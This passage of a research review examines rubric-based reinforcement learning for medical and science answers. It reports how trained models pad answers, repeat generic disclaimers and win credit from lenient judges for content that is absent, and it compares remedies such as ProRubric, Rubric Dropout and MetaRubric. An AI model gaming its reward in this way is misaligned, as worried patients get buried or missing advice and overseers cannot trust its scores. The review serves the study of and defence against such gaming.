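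The results fit this explanation. The share of presence items met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance items met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The cause is a problem for anyone who wants to catch omissions, because presence items are the ones that detect them.

There are also reasons to doubt the judges without a rubric. They were instructed to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which is reasonable but counts against the trained model's style. Judges without a list are also the most likely to overlook an omission in the original answer. Some of the fall in factual correctness may also come from length. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence items contained more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed.

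As Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, their evidence for the cause is correlational, because they did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance. The milder decline on HealthBench doesn't establish the cause either, since the model had trained on the other rubrics and HealthBench's prompts also differ. They ran each configuration only once, the models were small by current standards, and the reference verdicts all came from other models.

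### Filled gaps and padding

An answer can get longer without being padded. If the model learns to warn against ibuprofen, the extra sentence fills a gap. If it also lists ten drugs that the woman would never take and repeats the advice to see a doctor, that padding makes the warning harder to find. A rubric made up only of presence items would give both answers full marks.

The medical results seem to include some of each. About half of the rubric weight was for criteria that required specific statements, such as a fact about blood volume in pregnancy. The share of these criteria that the model met rose from 21.1% to 33.7%, which accounts for a little under half of the total gain. Many of the newly met criteria probably reflect real additions, and the judges without a rubric also found the answers more complete.

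Criteria for safety disclaimers made up 8.4% of the weight but produced over a fifth of the gain in score, because the share of these criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A sentence about consulting a healthcare provider fits almost any medical question, so the model can learn it once and earn points for it across questions. Medical students similarly learn an examination checklist as a routine.

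*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) separates useful content from padding more directly by giving medical answers two scores. The first, coverage, is the usual HealthBench score. The second, appropriateness, is based on a separate set of physician-written items that were not used in training. One criterion, for example, is whether an emergency referral is stated clearly and not buried in a long text.

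The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the usual weighted sum of item verdicts. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written items for the case. Even when an answer that long includes an item, a worried parent may get little use from it.

To see what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore drop its most important advice, name one more relevant item without analysing it, and still earn a higher reward. The same weakness hid missing facts in the averaged scores for clinical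 notes.

Judges without a rubric again preferred the original model in medicine, one in 65.7% of pairs and another in 93.6%. In science, one judge preferred the original in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. Preferences without a rubric can evidently depend heavily on the choice of judge, so the separate physician-written items are better evidence of the decline. But a language model applied those items too, and no clinician graded the answers.

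### Items that must all hold

The remedy proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is ProRubric, which sorts the items for each prompt into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets everything in it. If *qᵢ* is 1 when the answer meets item *i* and 0 otherwise, the credit for a group is the product of its verdicts:

group credit = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

The reward is then the share of the total weight that belongs to fully met groups. In the warfarin rubric, one group could contain the ibuprofen warning and the paracetamol suggestion, worth 14 points together, and the other could contain rest, ice and when to see a doctor, worth 8. The incomplete answer would earn 8 of 22 points, or 0.36 instead of 0.55, because suggesting paracetamol no longer earns anything without the warning.

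Each group also has a failure clause, which withholds all its credit if the answer does something specific, such as delaying urgent care. The researchers compared ProRubric with several alternatives, running each three times:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
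| Same items, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness, so padding isn't just a matter of length. Grouping the same items without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. Only the scoring method changed, so this result is stronger evidence about cause than a correlation would be.

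However, a single score for the whole list worked just as well, which fits the earlier result from Gunjal and colleagues. So did a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group, so the results don't show that all the items in a group need to hold. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from not rewarding each item separately. In science, the simpler alternatives recovered much less than ProRubric did, so the rewritten descriptions seem to matter there.

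Training with ProRubric still leaves appropriateness 17 points below where it started. The trained model's answers are 9,800 characters long, compared with 3,000 for the original model, because adding material can still earn credit in another group. Deleting the key recommendation lowers the score by 2.2 points, more than before but still very little. Grouping also creates compound items, and judges often credit those when an answer meets only part of them.

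Training the same model to imitate sample answers from the rubric dataset, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched ProRubric's gain on HealthBench. But it lowered the score on MedQA, a medical exam, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left that score almost unchanged. A weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points in creative and practical writing, so it does not always do harm.

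### Dropping items at random

The other two remedies deal mainly with mistakes by the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) argues that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit because a shortcut that earns a reward once will keep earning it. For example, if a tidy bulleted summary always passes the item "well organised", the model will learn to write one regardless of the content. The method removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, usually about 30% or 50%. The judge grades all answers to a prompt on the same remaining items, so the comparison between them stays fair.

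The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge to check progress on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the stronger judge's scores peaked and then fell while the training judge's continued to rise. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the two larger models, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
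|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |

The largest gains are 3.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The medical gain is uncertain because it comes from one run of the 4B model with 50% dropout, and a second run with the same settings scored 23.1, no better than the model without dropout. The other comparisons between dropout and no dropout have only one run each.

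Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the 8B model's peak score without dropout was 10 points higher than its score late in training with dropout. Stopping at the peak would have helped more than dropout did, and the measure Mahmoud and colleagues developed might show when to stop. But early stopping may not prevent padding. In one set of runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

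Some rubrics repeat a requirement in different words, which makes ordinary dropout less effective. If two items cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues tested Block Dropout, which removes similar items together. It beat ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the 4B medical model, and averaging both runs of each method reduces it to less than 1 point.

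Dropping items at random has a drawback for catching omissions, because it can remove the ibuprofen warning as easily as an item about style. Yang and colleagues mention exempting essential items as a possible extension but did not explore it. Dropout also fails to remove most of the false credit. Late in training, items that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected made up 37.2% of all items for the 8B medical model with 50% dropout, compared with 40.4% without dropout.

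### Checking that the content is there

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, October 2026) focuses on "vacuous credit", which is credit for content that is completely absent. In one example, a rubric requires the model to ask where a patient lives. The model only notes that guidelines vary by region, but the judge marks the item as met.

They tested how common this is by deliberately removing content, much as Fox and colleagues did with clinical notes. They took 1,000 answers from training in which the judge had credited an item, and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to meet it. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the items, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the two judges credited 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively, so removing the essential content made surprisingly little difference.

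The test covers only items that the judge had already credited, so it doesn't give an error rate for all items. Some deletions may also have left traces of the deleted content, a problem that Fox and colleagues often ran into. Even so, the result weakens the case for closed checks with a cheap judge, because the judge was given the exact item to look for and still failed to detect that it was missing.

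MetaRubric asks the judge for three scores on each item. The first is for whether the answer satisfies the item, the second for whether it contains the required content, and the third for whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

item credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

If the warfarin answer implies caution about painkillers but never mentions ibuprofen, a low coverage score should limit its credit. The reward also falls by up to half if the answer is irrelevant, incoherent or padded. As a further check, a small model tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only the text of the answer. If the text doesn't name the painkiller to avoid, the model can't learn it, and padding doesn't help.

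After each stage of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to groups of checklist items that the model often fails, and it rewrites unclear items. For example, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location". The table shows accuracy scores on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench. Dr. GRPO is a variant of the training algorithm that doesn't reweight or rewrite items.

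| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

MetaRubric clearly beats ordinary GRPO, but changing the algorithm alone achieves most of that gain, and for Qwen3-4B it achieves slightly more than MetaRubric does. Removing the evidence checks lowered MetaRubric's score for that model by 1.22 points, so the checks seem to contribute. Each configuration ran only once. The scores measure accuracy, not completeness, so they provide little evidence about whether the trained models leave out less.

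Fan and Yoon allow revisions to clarify an item but not to change what the original rubric requires. This keeps the rubric from drifting towards whatever the model already does, but it also preserves any gaps. If the rubric's author forgot the ibuprofen warning, MetaRubric won't add it. Catching that omission would take a method such as RubricArmor, which looks for bad answers that the rubric lets through.
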